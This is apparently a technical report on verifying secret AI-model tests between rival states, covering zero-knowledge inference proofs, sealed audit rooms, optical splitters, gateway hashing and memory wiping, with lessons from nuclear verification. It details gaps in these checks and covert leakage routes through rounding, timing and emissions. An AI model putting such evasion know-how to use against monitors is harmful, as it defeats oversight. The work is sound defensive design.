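Solberg's system, Sable, proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, or 44 tokens per second. That is 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model takes. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and at the sizes Solberg tested, about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. If each question needed its own proof, ten tests of 2,000 questions would be enough. In its present form, the system therefore suits only models whose weights are already public.

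Solberg points out that FlashProve, by default, checks only the model's most likely next token in each window. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could process 2,000 windows of 1,024 tokens in a little over five hours, which seems practical for a treaty even with a bigger model. Checking a million tokens of written answers, with one window for each token, would take a single H100 about 108 days.

An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but the standard is looser than requiring each token to be the model's first choice. A reply that someone has cut short also passes as a genuine shorter reply. These gaps matter a great deal when the host is trying to get answers wrong, though they matter little to a customer who wants to know that a provider has not swapped in a cheaper model.

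The two states could write questions with single-token answers, such as a number, so that the default check is enough. The test would then cover only what the model can answer without reasoning first, which may be much less than it can answer with reasoning.

Song, an independent researcher, avoids the integer conversion by checking a random sample of the model's ordinary calculations and allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering this limit from 50% to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Even a 10% limit would be loose for a test in which changing one word can spoil an answer.

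### What a proof hides

FlashProve hides the weights, but hiding the architecture is harder because the equations follow the model's structure. Song wants to conceal the number of layers, their width and whether the model is divided into specialised parts, but the current version still fixes the rough dimensions and leaves hiding across different architectures to future work. *NanoZK* (2026) makes the proof for each component about the same size, whatever the component's dimensions, so proof sizes reveal nothing about the architecture beyond what the host discloses. However, its experiments went only up to a width of 768, far smaller than in today's large models.

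The host has to see the questions to run the model on them, which is the more serious problem for an inspector. Because the host has already committed to the weights, it cannot retrain the model for that test, but the inspector would need 2,000 new questions for the next one. The inspector would also receive the model's answers unless the proof covered the scoring too, which would require the host's software to have the answer key.

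Proofs may be more useful after the test. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests they could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, and Constantin mentions regulators checking that a provider's chips are serving approved models. In the invented case, the inspector could send the deployed model harmless questions and ask for proofs that the answers came from the weights that passed the test. It would not have to reveal any of its secret questions.

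The two techniques could also be combined by running the proof software inside the enclave. The host would then not see the questions unless it broke the enclave, and the inspector could check the answers without trusting the chip. Breaking the chip could still leak the weights or the questions, but it would not let anyone forge a proof. The inspector would still have to examine the proof software, and that work is unfinished even for FlashProve. Its developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

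## Running the test in a sealed room with each side's own machines

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it, and nobody has found a way to prove that a modern chip has no hidden function. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains the difficulty. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. An inspector could in theory photograph each layer and strip it away to reach the next, but this would destroy the chip. Nor can anyone prove that two chips are identical, so a state could take fifty apart, find nothing wrong and still not know whether the fifty-first had been altered. Random checks work if a cheat has to alter many chips, but they are much weaker if one altered chip in the right machine is enough.

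A photograph of a chip may not reveal a hidden function. Researchers have tampered with a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, without adding parts or changing the layout (cited in Cankaya, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*). Ilhan, Withers and others surveyed ways to check a chip during design and manufacture, and concluded that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker (cited in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026).

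Engineers can respond by making the equipment so simple that both sides can inspect all of it, or by arranging the test so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

### Barriers small enough to inspect

In 2019, the nuclear specialists Kütt and Glaser proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose circuits are coarser and simpler than today's. Kowitt and colleagues think this eases the problem without removing it, because an old computer still runs stored software, which somebody also has to check.

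Their own device, from MIT and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, has no software. It consists of about 500 resistors, capacitors, diodes and transistors of common types, each big enough to X-ray, cut open or test on a bench. A generator fires short bursts of neutrons through the object at a detector two metres away. Slower neutrons arrive later, so a neutron's arrival time gives its energy, and the circuit counts only the arrival times that the two sides have agreed on:

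1. When a burst ends, a capacitor starts charging at a steady rate, so its voltage serves as a clock.
2. Two comparators switch when the voltage passes levels that the operators set beforehand. The first opens a time window and the second closes it.
3. Outside the window, a transistor shorts the detector's signal to ground. Inside the window, the signal passes through.
4. The next stage keeps pulses of the height that neutrons produce and discards most of those from gamma rays.
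5. A chain of switches counts the remaining pulses and shows the total on a row of lights.

Only the 15 parts in step 3 carry the full signal, so the host has to check those most carefully. Later stages receive nothing from outside the window.

In the main test, a foil of highly enriched uranium (91.7% uranium-235) represented the genuine warhead part and a plate of depleted uranium represented the hoax. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons that arrive about 56 microseconds after the burst, so the team counted neutrons between 54 and 58 microseconds. They also counted between 95 and 105 microseconds, where neither uranium isotope absorbs strongly, and divided the first rate by the second. Without the second count, a host could imitate uranium-235 with any material that absorbs neutrons generally. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, a gap of six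 standard deviations.

That result comes from two days when the neutron generator ran fairly steadily. Kowitt and colleagues left out a third day, when its output varied by more than 15%. The raw ratios from that day are only about three standard deviations apart. Counting in both windows at once should fix this, but the present circuit can count in only one at a time.

The hoax was also easy to detect, because the two samples were at opposite extremes of enrichment. The team has not yet tried plutonium, or a hoax with the right material in the wrong shape. Kowitt and colleagues do not address how to authenticate the equipment outside the circuit, which includes the detector, the high-voltage supply, the cables and the generator. They also accept that a supplier could still slip in a doctored component.

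### Fast machines that neither side has to trust

AI equipment cannot shrink this far. An H100 chip has more than 100 million times as many transistors as that circuit has parts, and the invented model needs at least 13 of these chips.

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advises the field to put much less effort into AI chips that two rivals could both trust. Nuclear researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything more complex than extremely simple custom chips. Cankaya's 2026 working paper proposes that each side use its own machines and that both sides inspect only the simple parts that control how information moves between them.

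A *splitter* sends the light from one optical fibre into two, so putting one on a line gives both sides the same message. The simplest kind is two glass cores fused together. It has no electronics in which to hide anything, and either side can examine it under a microscope.

A *one-way link* has a laser but no light sensor at the sending end, and a sensor but no laser at the receiving end. The inspector uses one to send requests into the room where the checking happens. The host adds splitters to the link and watches for light travelling the wrong way.

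Outgoing messages need more care, because a device could hide a signal in their timing or in the light itself. The host therefore runs a relay that converts the light into an electrical signal, then sends the message on as new light, on the host's schedule. Because the inspector has no reason to trust the relay, another splitter returns a copy of the relayed message to the inspector's machine, which checks that the relay has not changed the message.

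Each side also divides its own computing between two devices. A fast AI chip, which may come from any supplier, runs the model. A small, slow device that the side built itself gives the chip its work and checks the result. For example, to check that a model gave a certain answer last Tuesday, the small device sends the chip the weights and the question but not the recorded answer. A tampered chip cannot copy an answer it never received, so it can match the recorded answer only by doing the calculation.

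Cankaya points to some precedent for using a small device to check a large one. In TrustGuard, a research prototype, a simple "sentry" repeats a processor's arithmetic before letting any output leave. The sentry took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that mathematicians might be able to prove it correct.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the host's model has passed its weapons test and is now in use. The inspector wants to know whether the answers leaving the host's data centre really come from that model. In Cankaya's design, an audit would go like this:

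1. A user's request enters a group of AI machines over a fibre, and the answer leaves over the same fibre. A small device on the line, called a *network tap*, hashes the traffic in slices. It has no way to tell a chatbot's answer from a file download, which keeps it simple.
2. The hashes go to the inspector over a line with a splitter, so the host sees everything the inspector sees. The host computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
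3. The host stores the traffic and writes a *manifest*, a list of what each stretch of it was. The inspector does not have to believe the manifest, because the audit will test it.
4. Perhaps weeks later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and sends them into the sealed room over the one-way link.
5. The host delivers the matching traffic to the room, with the manifest entries and everything needed to repeat the calculation, including the weights.
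6. The room contains three small clusters of computers. The host trusts one, the inspector another and a third party the last. All three receive identical data, and each checks it against the hashes and the manifest.
7. Each cluster runs the model again on the user's request and checks that the answer comes out the same.
8. Each then applies the treaty's rules, such as whether the model is on the approved list.
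9. The clusters compare their verdicts. If all three agree, a message goes out through the host's relay to both sides. When nothing is wrong, it contains only the hashes that the inspector asked about.

The audit can also end early. If the host cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, the host has failed the audit. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, the cause might be a false manifest or an ordinary fault. If the clusters' outputs differ, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins. A cluster rigged to produce a mismatch would still send the inspector one bit of information, so the two sides must also agree on how many mismatches to tolerate.

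Only the hashing has to happen while the user is waiting. The inspector can also return to old records with better software, so a host that wanted to cheat would have to guess what that software might find.

### Getting the same answer three times

Step 7 is hard because rounding depends on both the chip and the order of the additions, and a tiny difference can change a word in the model's output. Cankaya argues that a different machine can still reproduce a calculation exactly if the host records how the original was run. The record has to include the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the host divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment while a model is running.

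Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay with Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The invented model is 250 times as large, and the replay software is a proof of concept not yet optimised for speed. Speed matters less here than in a commercial service, because the machines in the room check only a small sample.

A test with one verdict at the end needs less precision. If rounding gave the three clusters scores of 288, 290 and 291 out of 2,000, all three would still report a pass. Their verdicts could differ only near the pass mark, where one cluster might count 399 correct answers and another 400.

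Duplicate computation protects against tampering only if the three clusters do not share a flaw. They should therefore have different suppliers and as little common code as possible. That will be difficult, because few companies make chips that can run the largest models.

### Emptying the machines afterwards

When an audit ends, the inspector's cluster still has the host's weights in its memory. The two sides could destroy the machines after every audit, but Cankaya describes a cheaper method. The operators fill the memory with random data that no software can compress, then request randomly chosen pieces of it under a tight deadline. If a terabyte of weights is still in memory, a terabyte of the random data won't fit, and the machine can't answer some of the requests.

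The deadline is meant to stop the machine from fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere. A server takes roughly 70 to 200 billionths of a second to read its own memory, but one or two millionths of a second to fetch data from another server. Unplugging the other machines makes the check even easier.

Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a whole group of AI machines would take tens of minutes, and that wiping their solid-state drives would take hours. Wiping the drives is also less certain to work, because they contain spare capacity that ordinary commands may not reach. It would be simpler to use machines without drives in a sealed room. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, is in the early stages of experiments on memory wiping.

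### Putting secret questions in the room

Cankaya designed the room mainly to audit a model in use, where nearly all the secrets belong to the host. The weapons test could run in the same room, with the host supplying the weights and the inspector the 2,000 questions, but this changes the problem in two ways.

First, all three clusters receive the same data, so the questions would go into a computer that the host built, in the host's own data centre. At 100 words each, 2,000 questions come to about a megabyte, roughly a millionth of the size of the model. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep hidden signals on the host's ordinary servers below some kilobits per second, but much harder to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, all the questions would leak in under three hours, so the sealed room would need far stricter protection in both directions. Cankaya already requires this to protect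 the host's secrets, and suggests that it is feasible because the room could be as small as three server racks.

If the inspector kept the questions out of the host's cluster, the host could not work out the verdict for itself before releasing it, and would again have to rely on the limit of one bit per verdict.

Second, holding back the expected answer no longer protects the inspector, because a tampered chip can produce a false pass in a weapons test just by answering badly, whereas in an audit it has to match a record it has not seen. The inspector would discover the tampering if another cluster scored much higher. But if one manufacturer had made and tampered with the chips in all three clusters, all three could produce the same false pass. So the inspector's cluster has to use AI chips that the host could not have influenced, even if they are slower.

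### A gateway that hashes all the traffic

Cankaya and colleagues give a more detailed design for the tap in the first step of the audit. Their "Secure Gateway Device" would sit on every line between a data centre's AI machines and the outside world, to stop the host from secretly running other work on those machines and getting the results out.

Network messages carry addressing information as well as content, and some of that information consists of arbitrary numbers in which a host could hide data. The gateway replaces these with random numbers. Anyone who chose the replacements alone could hide data in them too, so both sides take part in choosing them. Each side's device commits to a string of bits before seeing the other's, so neither side can control the result. Both then reveal their strings, and the gateway writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match. For example,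 if the host committed to 1011 and the inspector to 0110, the result is 1101.

The gateway then releases the messages on a fixed schedule and hashes their contents for the inspector. Splitters let each side check the other's part of the work, so the gateway doesn't need any processor that both sides trust.

The biggest remaining gap is in the model's own answers. An inspector who cannot repeat a calculation exactly has to tolerate small differences, and a host could use those differences to carry data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 AI chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would close most of this gap, so the gateway depends on the same unfinished software as the sealed room.

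So far the gateway exists only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical line at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, more than 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans up messages at that speed, though not for two owners who distrust each other. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device, and that the parts would cost much less than the engineers' time.

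### The host's own site or neutral ground

Harack and colleagues, in their 2025 report from Oxford, propose doing the checking in a third country. The host's data centre produces hashes of its work, much as in Cankaya's design. Later the host reveals the underlying data inside a *neutral mutually verified data centre*, which both sides help build and guard. Nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building if someone attacks it.

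The Oxford proposal relies on enclaves for the checking, so it shares their weaknesses, although joint guards would make physical attacks on the chips much harder. Cankaya's three clusters do not rely on enclaves for this, but the two proposals are otherwise similar. Harack and colleagues raised the possibility of using separate hashing devices from the host, the inspector and a third party if they could not all trust a single device, and the gateway design develops the same principle.

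If the room is in the host's own data centre, the host never has to send its weights anywhere, even in encrypted form. But a country with many data centres would need many such rooms, and each is another place where something could leak. A neutral site would require only one building, or a few in different countries, but the host would have to send its weights there, and the country that owns the land could always seize the building.

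The host's site seems the better choice for routine audits of a model in use because of the amount of data involved. Neutral ground looks fairer for the weapons test because the test is occasional, both sides bring secrets to it, and neither should have to leave them in a building the other controls.

Harack and colleagues think that construction could plausibly start at once, but say that the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. One problem is that a building with no connection to the outside world protects secrets best, but the cameras and sensors monitoring it have to send their signals out. They call developing neutral data centres, or discovering that they are infeasible, a major crux for AI verification. Scher and Thiergart, who in 2024 called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", list such data centres among the mechanisms whose development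 must start early.

### Who should supply the equipment?

A host that supplies the equipment has little reason to fear for its secrets, but the inspector has to wonder whether the machine can display any result other than "pass". Torland, the host in the British-Norwegian exercise of 2010, insisted on this arrangement, and the inspectors left with low confidence in their results.

If the inspector supplies the equipment, the doubts pass to the host. Kowitt and colleagues borrow a remedy from Engel and Danagoulian. The inspector brings n copies of the device, the host takes n − 2 of them apart, and the two survivors do the measuring. If the inspector has tampered with two copies, the chance that both survive is

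2/(n(n − 1))

or 1 in 45 for ten copies. A single tampered copy would survive one time in five, however, and the host would then have to notice that the two remaining devices behave differently. The method suits a circuit made of cheap parts. For a machine with 13 AI chips, ten copies would mean destroying 104 of them, and the host would learn little from the pieces.

Building the equipment together, as Britain and Norway did, lets both sides know the full design. Each may still worry about the parts the other bought, or about a flaw the other's engineers noticed and kept to themselves. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could manufacture simpler chips together in older factories. They doubt this would work for the most advanced chips, because the companies and governments would not want to expose their trade secrets. They also recommend publishing designs and paying outsiders to find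 flaws, since even two great powers working together could miss some.

When each side brings its own machines, neither has to take the other's word about a chip, but doubts about the room remain. The host and the inspector each have to believe that nothing leaves the other's cluster except through the relay. Both also depend on whoever installs the machines and supplies the electricity, and Cankaya lists secure installation and secure power among the unsolved problems.

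### How the sealed room compares

Many of the parts already exist. Stock exchanges and security agencies use network taps, and splitters are ordinary commercial products. But nobody appears to have built the three-cluster room, the gateway or the neutral data centre, even as a prototype. Cankaya calls the working paper a draft and invites experts to find its mistakes.

Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback that could replace the room if they become practical. That may happen sooner than the paper's figures suggest. Its estimates use a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. FlashProve, at the speed reported in November 2026, would take about 19 seconds for the same number of tokens on a model 30 times as large, though its default check is looser than a full replay. Proofs could soon make the room unnecessary for audits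 of a model in use, but the weapons test would still need it because the host would otherwise see the questions.

The three-cluster room would need little hardware. Three copies of the invented model would fit on 39 AI chips, about 0.02% of the chips in a 200,000-chip data centre. Nobody has priced the guards, shielding and engineering, but they would probably cost more than the chips.

| | Sealed room with separate machines | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
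|---|---|---|---|
| What each side has to trust | Its own machines, the optical parts and the guards | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access to the chip | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Cost | At least three runs of each test; Cankaya's target for the whole monitoring system is under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% | Less than 5% extra on an H100 chip | 72 to 94 times the computing time of running the model |
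| Readiness | A design, with some parts on sale and others in early experiments | In commercial use; tested on a proprietary model in August 2026 | A working prototype since November 2026 |
| Model size | No fixed limit, but exact replay shown only for 4 billion parameters | So far, a proprietary model that fits on one 80-gigabyte chip | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token |

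## How the host checks that nothing else can leave

Whichever machine runs the test will hold the host's weights for several hours, along with scoring software that the inspector wrote. Before loading the real model, the host therefore has to certify the equipment, which means checking that it cannot reveal secrets. Most of the protective rules that MacArthur and colleagues set out in 2001 for the Mayak plutonium system have a counterpart for AI.

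They grouped the ways secrets could escape by how each one crosses the barrier. One connection has to carry the answer out. Other connections and activities, such as the power supply and maintenance, cross the barrier for different reasons. The equipment also gives off energy, including sound, light and radio waves. The host has to check every crossing, so they wanted as few as possible.

### Before the test: rules for building the machine

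The first precaution is to keep unnecessary secrets out of the machine. The Mayak software analysed only a narrow band of gamma-ray energies. An AI test machine likewise needs only the weights and the software that runs them, not training data or customer records. The host should also decrypt the weights before loading them, so that the key protecting them in storage never enters the machine.

Data should flow in one direction. At Mayak it would have gone from the detectors to the analysers, then to the computer that applied the thresholds, and finally to the display, which could not send anything back. In an AI test, the model's answers go to the scoring software, the score goes to a separate device that compares it with 400, and the verdict goes to the light. The light needs no return line, and the host can trace the cables to confirm that there isn't one.

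Simple circuits without software should control what crosses the barrier. The Mayak operator had only a few switches, and the input circuit passed on only the closing of a switch. The output circuit carried one bit per line. In the American prototype that Russian visitors saw in 2000, each result could change only once per measurement, and the computers inside could not reprogram the circuit. For AI tests, the equivalent is a small output device that accepts one bit from the test, releases it at a fixed time and ignores everything else until both sides reset it.

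Input is harder to limit, because a terabyte of weights and about a megabyte of questions have to get in. The host can load everything through one port, disconnect and seal the port, and only then allow anyone to press the start button. The loading equipment has been connected to a machine that holds secrets, so it has to stay in the room too.

A single failure must not release a secret. Each door of the main Mayak cabinet had two switches, so an open door would still be detected if one failed, and an unplugged switch cable had the same effect as an open door. The secret measurements never reached the final barrier, because the computer before it had already reduced them to yes or no. In an AI test, the comparison device does that computer's job and passes only a verdict to the output device. The output device still releases only one bit if the comparison device fails, and its own failure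 could release only the verdict, because it holds nothing else.

Cutting the machine's power should erase every secret in it. The Mayak computers started from chips that nobody could rewrite, and kept measurements only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. An AI machine can also work without drives, but its components store their built-in software in small rewritable memories that keep their contents without power. MacArthur and colleagues allowed a small memory of this kind if the program wrote a standard configuration into it at every start. A modern server has many such memories, and the host has to find each one and either lock it or compare its contents before and after the test.

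### How much shielding is enough?

The Mayak specification left the two sides to decide the level of shielding together. The prototype's cabinet was rated to let through about a thousandth of the radio power at 1 gigahertz, and its power-line filter less than a ten-billionth over a wide range of frequencies. These ratings covered only individual parts, so MacArthur and colleagues wanted someone to measure the assembled system and, if necessary, mark out an area around it that people had to keep clear of.

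The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most that a stray signal can carry:

C = B × log2(1 + S/N)

Here C is in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies in hertz, and S/N is the signal's strength divided by the noise's. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) uses this formula to work out how much protection a data centre needs. For a signal spread over 1 gigahertz, a limit of one kilobit per second requires the signal to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

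MIRI considered a few kilobits per second tolerable, though it was studying the opposite problem, a host that smuggles results past an inspector. At five kilobits per second, copying the invented model's weights would take about 50 years. But copying a 256-bit key would take a twentieth of a second, which is another reason to keep keys out of the machine. Copying the number of layers would take even less time.

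To limit the same range of frequencies to one bit during a six-hour test, the host would have to keep the signal about 30 trillion times weaker than the noise. It could not measure such a faint signal directly, but it could put a strong transmitter inside the enclosure, measure what gets out and calculate how much of a weaker signal would escape. MIRI reports tests in which some existing enclosures weakened radio signals by a factor of ten billion, and suggests adding artificial noise, sensors and physical inspections. A good cabinet would not be enough on its own, because an AI machine also needs openings for cooling and a heavy power supply.

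### Cutting the power

A circuit that the Mayak designers called the security watchdog would have cut the power to everything else if, for example, a door opened or a sensor detected tampering. It consisted of relays, with no chips or software. Its only connection to the computers was the power line, so their software could not disable it. The computers also received no signal showing whether the object was secret, so they could not use one to behave differently during rehearsals.

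The watchdog recognized non-secret test objects by the shape of their containers, which pressed one switch in the measuring chamber but not another. It treated any other container as secret. Model files have no shape, but the host could put non-secret models on a cartridge that fits a special slot, and the watchdog could keep the power off whenever the doors were open and that cartridge was missing.

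When the watchdog trips, the light should stay dark, because a signal giving the reason would be another output for the host to count and check.

An operator at Mayak could also cut the power by hand. The AI machine needs a manual switch too, but a host could use it to stop a test that the host expected to fail, so the agreement should specify what happens after someone uses the switch.

### Why the host need not prove all the software safe

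The test harness runs on an operating system and the software that drives the AI chips. Nobody could test all this software in every condition. Karpius and Williams, in *Designing Minimum Functionality Attribute Measurement Hardware*, note that a simple circuit may have only a handful of states, while a desktop computer has one for every combination of values in its processor and memory. The host can, however, try every input to the small output device and check whether it ever releases more than one verdict. If it doesn't, the limit of one bit per test holds for that output, whatever the harness does.

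Reading the code still matters, because a corrupted harness could use the verdict to reveal one bit of something else. It may also turn up honest mistakes, such as an unnecessary log, and functions that the test doesn't need. Commercial equipment is full of these functions because manufacturers want it to suit many customers. The Mayak specification required engineers to disable any they could not leave out.

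Even careful reading of the source code can miss something, because the compiler that translates it for the machine can add instructions of its own. Karpius and Williams recall how the programmer Ken Thompson made a compiler that added a secret password to a login program whose source code was clean. The compiler also added the same trick to new versions of itself. The host can reduce this risk by building the software with its own tools, but the inspector then faces the same risk from the host's tools.

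### The ways out, and what a failure would look like

The output device protects the host only if there is no other way out. The host should therefore go through each kind of leak and decide beforehand what would count as evidence of one:

| Way out | The host's check | Evidence that the check has failed |
|---|---|---|
| The declared output | The output device fixes the format and number of messages, and the host records a copy of each | An extra message, or one in the wrong format |
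| Storage | No drives; the host inspects the machine for undeclared memory and wipes it after the test | Contents that survive a power cut, or a part missing from the design |
| Network links | The host traces every cable and seals every unused connector | An unlisted cable, a broken seal or a signal on a line that should be silent |
| Timing | The verdict appears at a fixed time on the host's clock | A light that changes early or late |
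| Emissions | Shielding, power filters and sensors around the machine | A reading above the level recorded during rehearsal |
| People and equipment going home | Escorts, searches and a list of everything that enters | An item missing from the room, or an extra one in a bag |

Some leaks would leave none of this evidence. A verdict that reveals the wrong secret looks like any other verdict, so the host has to rely on the one-bit limit. If an emission is too weak for the host's sensors to detect, the host has to rely on its shielding calculations.

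The rules for visitors' equipment can be stricter than those for the test machine. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* calls for inspection equipment that is "incapable of acquiring sensitive information" and can perform only agreed tasks. Seals and hand tools can meet that standard, but a machine that runs the model cannot, because it has to hold the weights.

A precise list of equipment makes searches easier. The 1991 treaty on strategic weapons specified inspectors' equipment in detail. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists two satellite receivers that the inspected side had to provide, each with 16 spare batteries and manuals in English and Russian. An AI agreement could list every item in the same way, and the host could supply ordinary things such as paper and torches.

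### Rehearsing with a stand-in model

The host should see the whole procedure work before any secret enters the machine. The Mayak system had an open mode for this, in which engineers could open the doors and watch every step of a measurement on a non-secret object. At the demonstration in 2000, the American team measured two non-secret plutonium samples in open mode and then a weapon component in secure mode, with only the lights showing. The Russian visitors then chose one of the samples, and the American team measured it again in secure mode to show that its result was consistent.

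According to the UK Ministry of Defence, Britain and Norway used cobalt-60 in place of weapons material in their first device, which avoided the risk of spreading weapons knowledge and let them discuss every technical problem freely. A public AI model of about the same size could similarly stand in for the host's model. Both sides could watch it answer public questions, see its score on a screen and check that the light matched the score. They could then close the doors, run it again and look for anything that left besides the verdict.

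A public model has a serious weakness as a stand-in because software with access to the weights can recognise it. Karpius and Williams describe a similar problem with radiation detectors, which someone could alter to give a wrong answer only for an isotope missing from the test samples. Hiding the machine's mode from its computers does not solve this, because the software can work out the mode from the model it is given.

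The host therefore needs a second stand-in that the inspector has never seen. It could make a file with the same dimensions as the real model, train it briefly on public text so that it writes plausible sentences, and put a distinctive but harmless sequence of numbers in the weights. This rehearsal has to take place in secure mode because the dimensions are secret. Afterwards, the host can search the machine's memories and its own recordings for the sequence. If the sequence turns up anywhere it shouldn't, the equipment has failed, but the search could miss a disguised copy.

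The host should also rehearse emergencies. It can open each door, unplug each sensor and press the emergency button, checking every time that the power goes off. Where two switches guard one door, it should test them separately, because one working switch can hide the other's failure. The Mayak designers wanted a 100-hour run at the factory without any hardware or software failure. For six-hour tests, that would be about 16 full rehearsals in a row.

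### During the test

Once the real model is inside and the doors are closed, the host has no reason to touch the machine. The host's staff watch the seals, the clock and the sensors from outside, and the inspectors wait where the host can see them. If a component fails, nobody repairs it. Both sides accept that the light stays dark, empty the machine and arrange another test.

Power cuts are more disruptive here than they were at Mayak, where operators could repeat a measurement in about an hour. The host would have to reload a terabyte, and the inspector might want to supply new questions if it suspected that the host had caused the failure to get at the old ones. A backup power supply inside the guarded area would prevent many interruptions, but the watchdog has to be able to disconnect that as well.

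### After the test: wipe, keep or destroy

After the light shows the result, the machine still contains both sides' secrets. Cutting the power and filling the memory with random data removes most of them. Whether that is enough depends on who might try to recover the rest. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) describes wiping as making data infeasible to reach "for a given level of effort", and the host has to assume the effort of a rival state's best laboratory. The final guidelines (NIST, 2025) also cover how far users can trust a manufacturer's own wiping functions, which matters even more if the manufacturer is in the other country.

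Small remnants are the hardest to rule out. Suppose the machine's 13 AI chips have 1,040 gigabytes of memory between them, and the machine holds back 32 bytes, enough to record the model's main dimensions. If the host checks n bytes at random and a fraction p of the memory is wrong, its chance of noticing is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A million checks would have about a 1 in 32,500 chance of finding those 32 bytes. Reading back the entire memory would find them, unless they were in a small memory that the host had overlooked.

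This is why the host may never let equipment that has handled the weights leave. Once it is in the inspector's laboratory, the inspector can take it apart at leisure, and the host cannot get it back if someone later discovers a way to recover old data. But the inspector has good reason to want it. Karpius and Williams expect inspections before and during a measurement to be limited, so they think inspectors must get most of their confidence from examining the equipment afterwards, preferably at home and without the host present.

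Before any weights arrive, the inspector can pick one of several identical machines at random for the test and take others home to dismantle. The method works better when there are more copies to choose from and the inspector examines more of them. To limit the cost, the two sides could duplicate only a few of the AI chips, along with the output device, the comparison device and the watchdog, which are cheap.

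The used machine could stay on site for the next test, which would save the host the price of new chips. But it may still contain traces of the weights and the 2,000 questions, so neither side can leave it with the other, and both should seal the room and watch it. Destroying the machine after every test would avoid the long guard duty, and representatives of both sides could watch each chip go through the shredder. However, the host would have to buy new chips each time, and the evidence would be gone if someone later disputed the result. For a treaty with four tests a year, it seems sensible to keep the machine until it wears out or a dispute ends, and then destroy it on site.

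Existing agreements offer some help with custody. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 15 to the Inspection Protocol*, radiation detectors were stored in containers between inspections. If all the containers had been tampered with, or none of the detectors worked, the inspectors could use another set that they had brought to the point of entry for examination. MacArthur and colleagues likewise wanted five to ten spares for each component, and suggested protecting them with an approved vault, surveillance and seals. If the parties lost track of a component, it would have to be completely authenticated again. For an AI machine, the host should also recertify the replacement.

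### The host's checklist

For the invented one-terabyte model, the host's procedure might look like this:

| Step | What the host can demonstrate | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspect the machine and its cables | The parts it examined match the agreed design | The chips contain nothing hidden |
| 2. Try every input to the output device | It releases one verdict and then stops | Nobody swaps the device before the test |
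| 3. Trip each switch separately | The power goes off every time | The switches will still work on the day |
| 4. Measure the shielding after assembly | How much it weakens the signals tested | No other kind of signal gets through |
| 5. Rehearse with both stand-ins | The verdict appears on time and the sensors detect nothing else | The software behaves the same way with the real weights |
| 6. Load the weights and the 2,000 questions, seal the port and run the test for six hours | One verdict appears and the seals stay intact | The verdict depends on the score and not on another secret |
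| 7. Cut the power, overwrite the memory and read it all back | The memory it knows about contains only random data | It has found every memory |
| 8. Search everyone who leaves and lock up the machine | Every item on the list is where it should be | The guards are loyal and nobody can copy the seals |

Some of the assumptions in the last column are more worrying than others. The host can repeat most of the physical checks before each test, but an inspector's engineers could practise on a replica for years and then try only what had worked there. However, getting caught even once could end the agreement, which is a strong reason not to try. Cankaya suggests the host could insist on inspection teams from diverse backgrounds whose members watch one another.

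Cankaya also warns that a leak of fewer than ten bits from the test room could matter, and leaves open how much leakage, if any, the two sides should accept from technical failures and retries. Before the first test, the two sides should therefore agree on a maximum number of failed tests, as they would for mismatches in the sealed room.

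## How the inspector checks that the answer is true

The inspector has to rule out a machine whose light always shows "pass". Such a machine would meet every item on the host's checklist, because it would release one verdict at the right time, leak nothing else and have a clean memory afterwards. The barrier that protects the host's secrets also hides the score and the model's answers, so the inspector can't use them to detect a rigged result. For the Mayak plutonium system, MacArthur and colleagues recommended several layers of authentication: full documentation, tests on known objects, agreed procedures and random swapping of parts.

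### Open mode and secure mode

The Mayak system's *open mode*, which let the host rehearse, was also meant for the inspector. With a known plutonium sample in the chamber and screens attached to the computers, inspectors could check every step, from the spectrum to the comparison with the threshold, against what they already knew about the sample. They could also hash the software inside the machine and compare the result with the hash of an agreed copy.

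In *secure mode*, which was required for secret objects, only the red and green lights worked. Operators could also use it for non-secret samples, so an inspector could ask them to test the same sample in both modes and check that the lights matched. The American team showed this to its Russian visitors in 2000.

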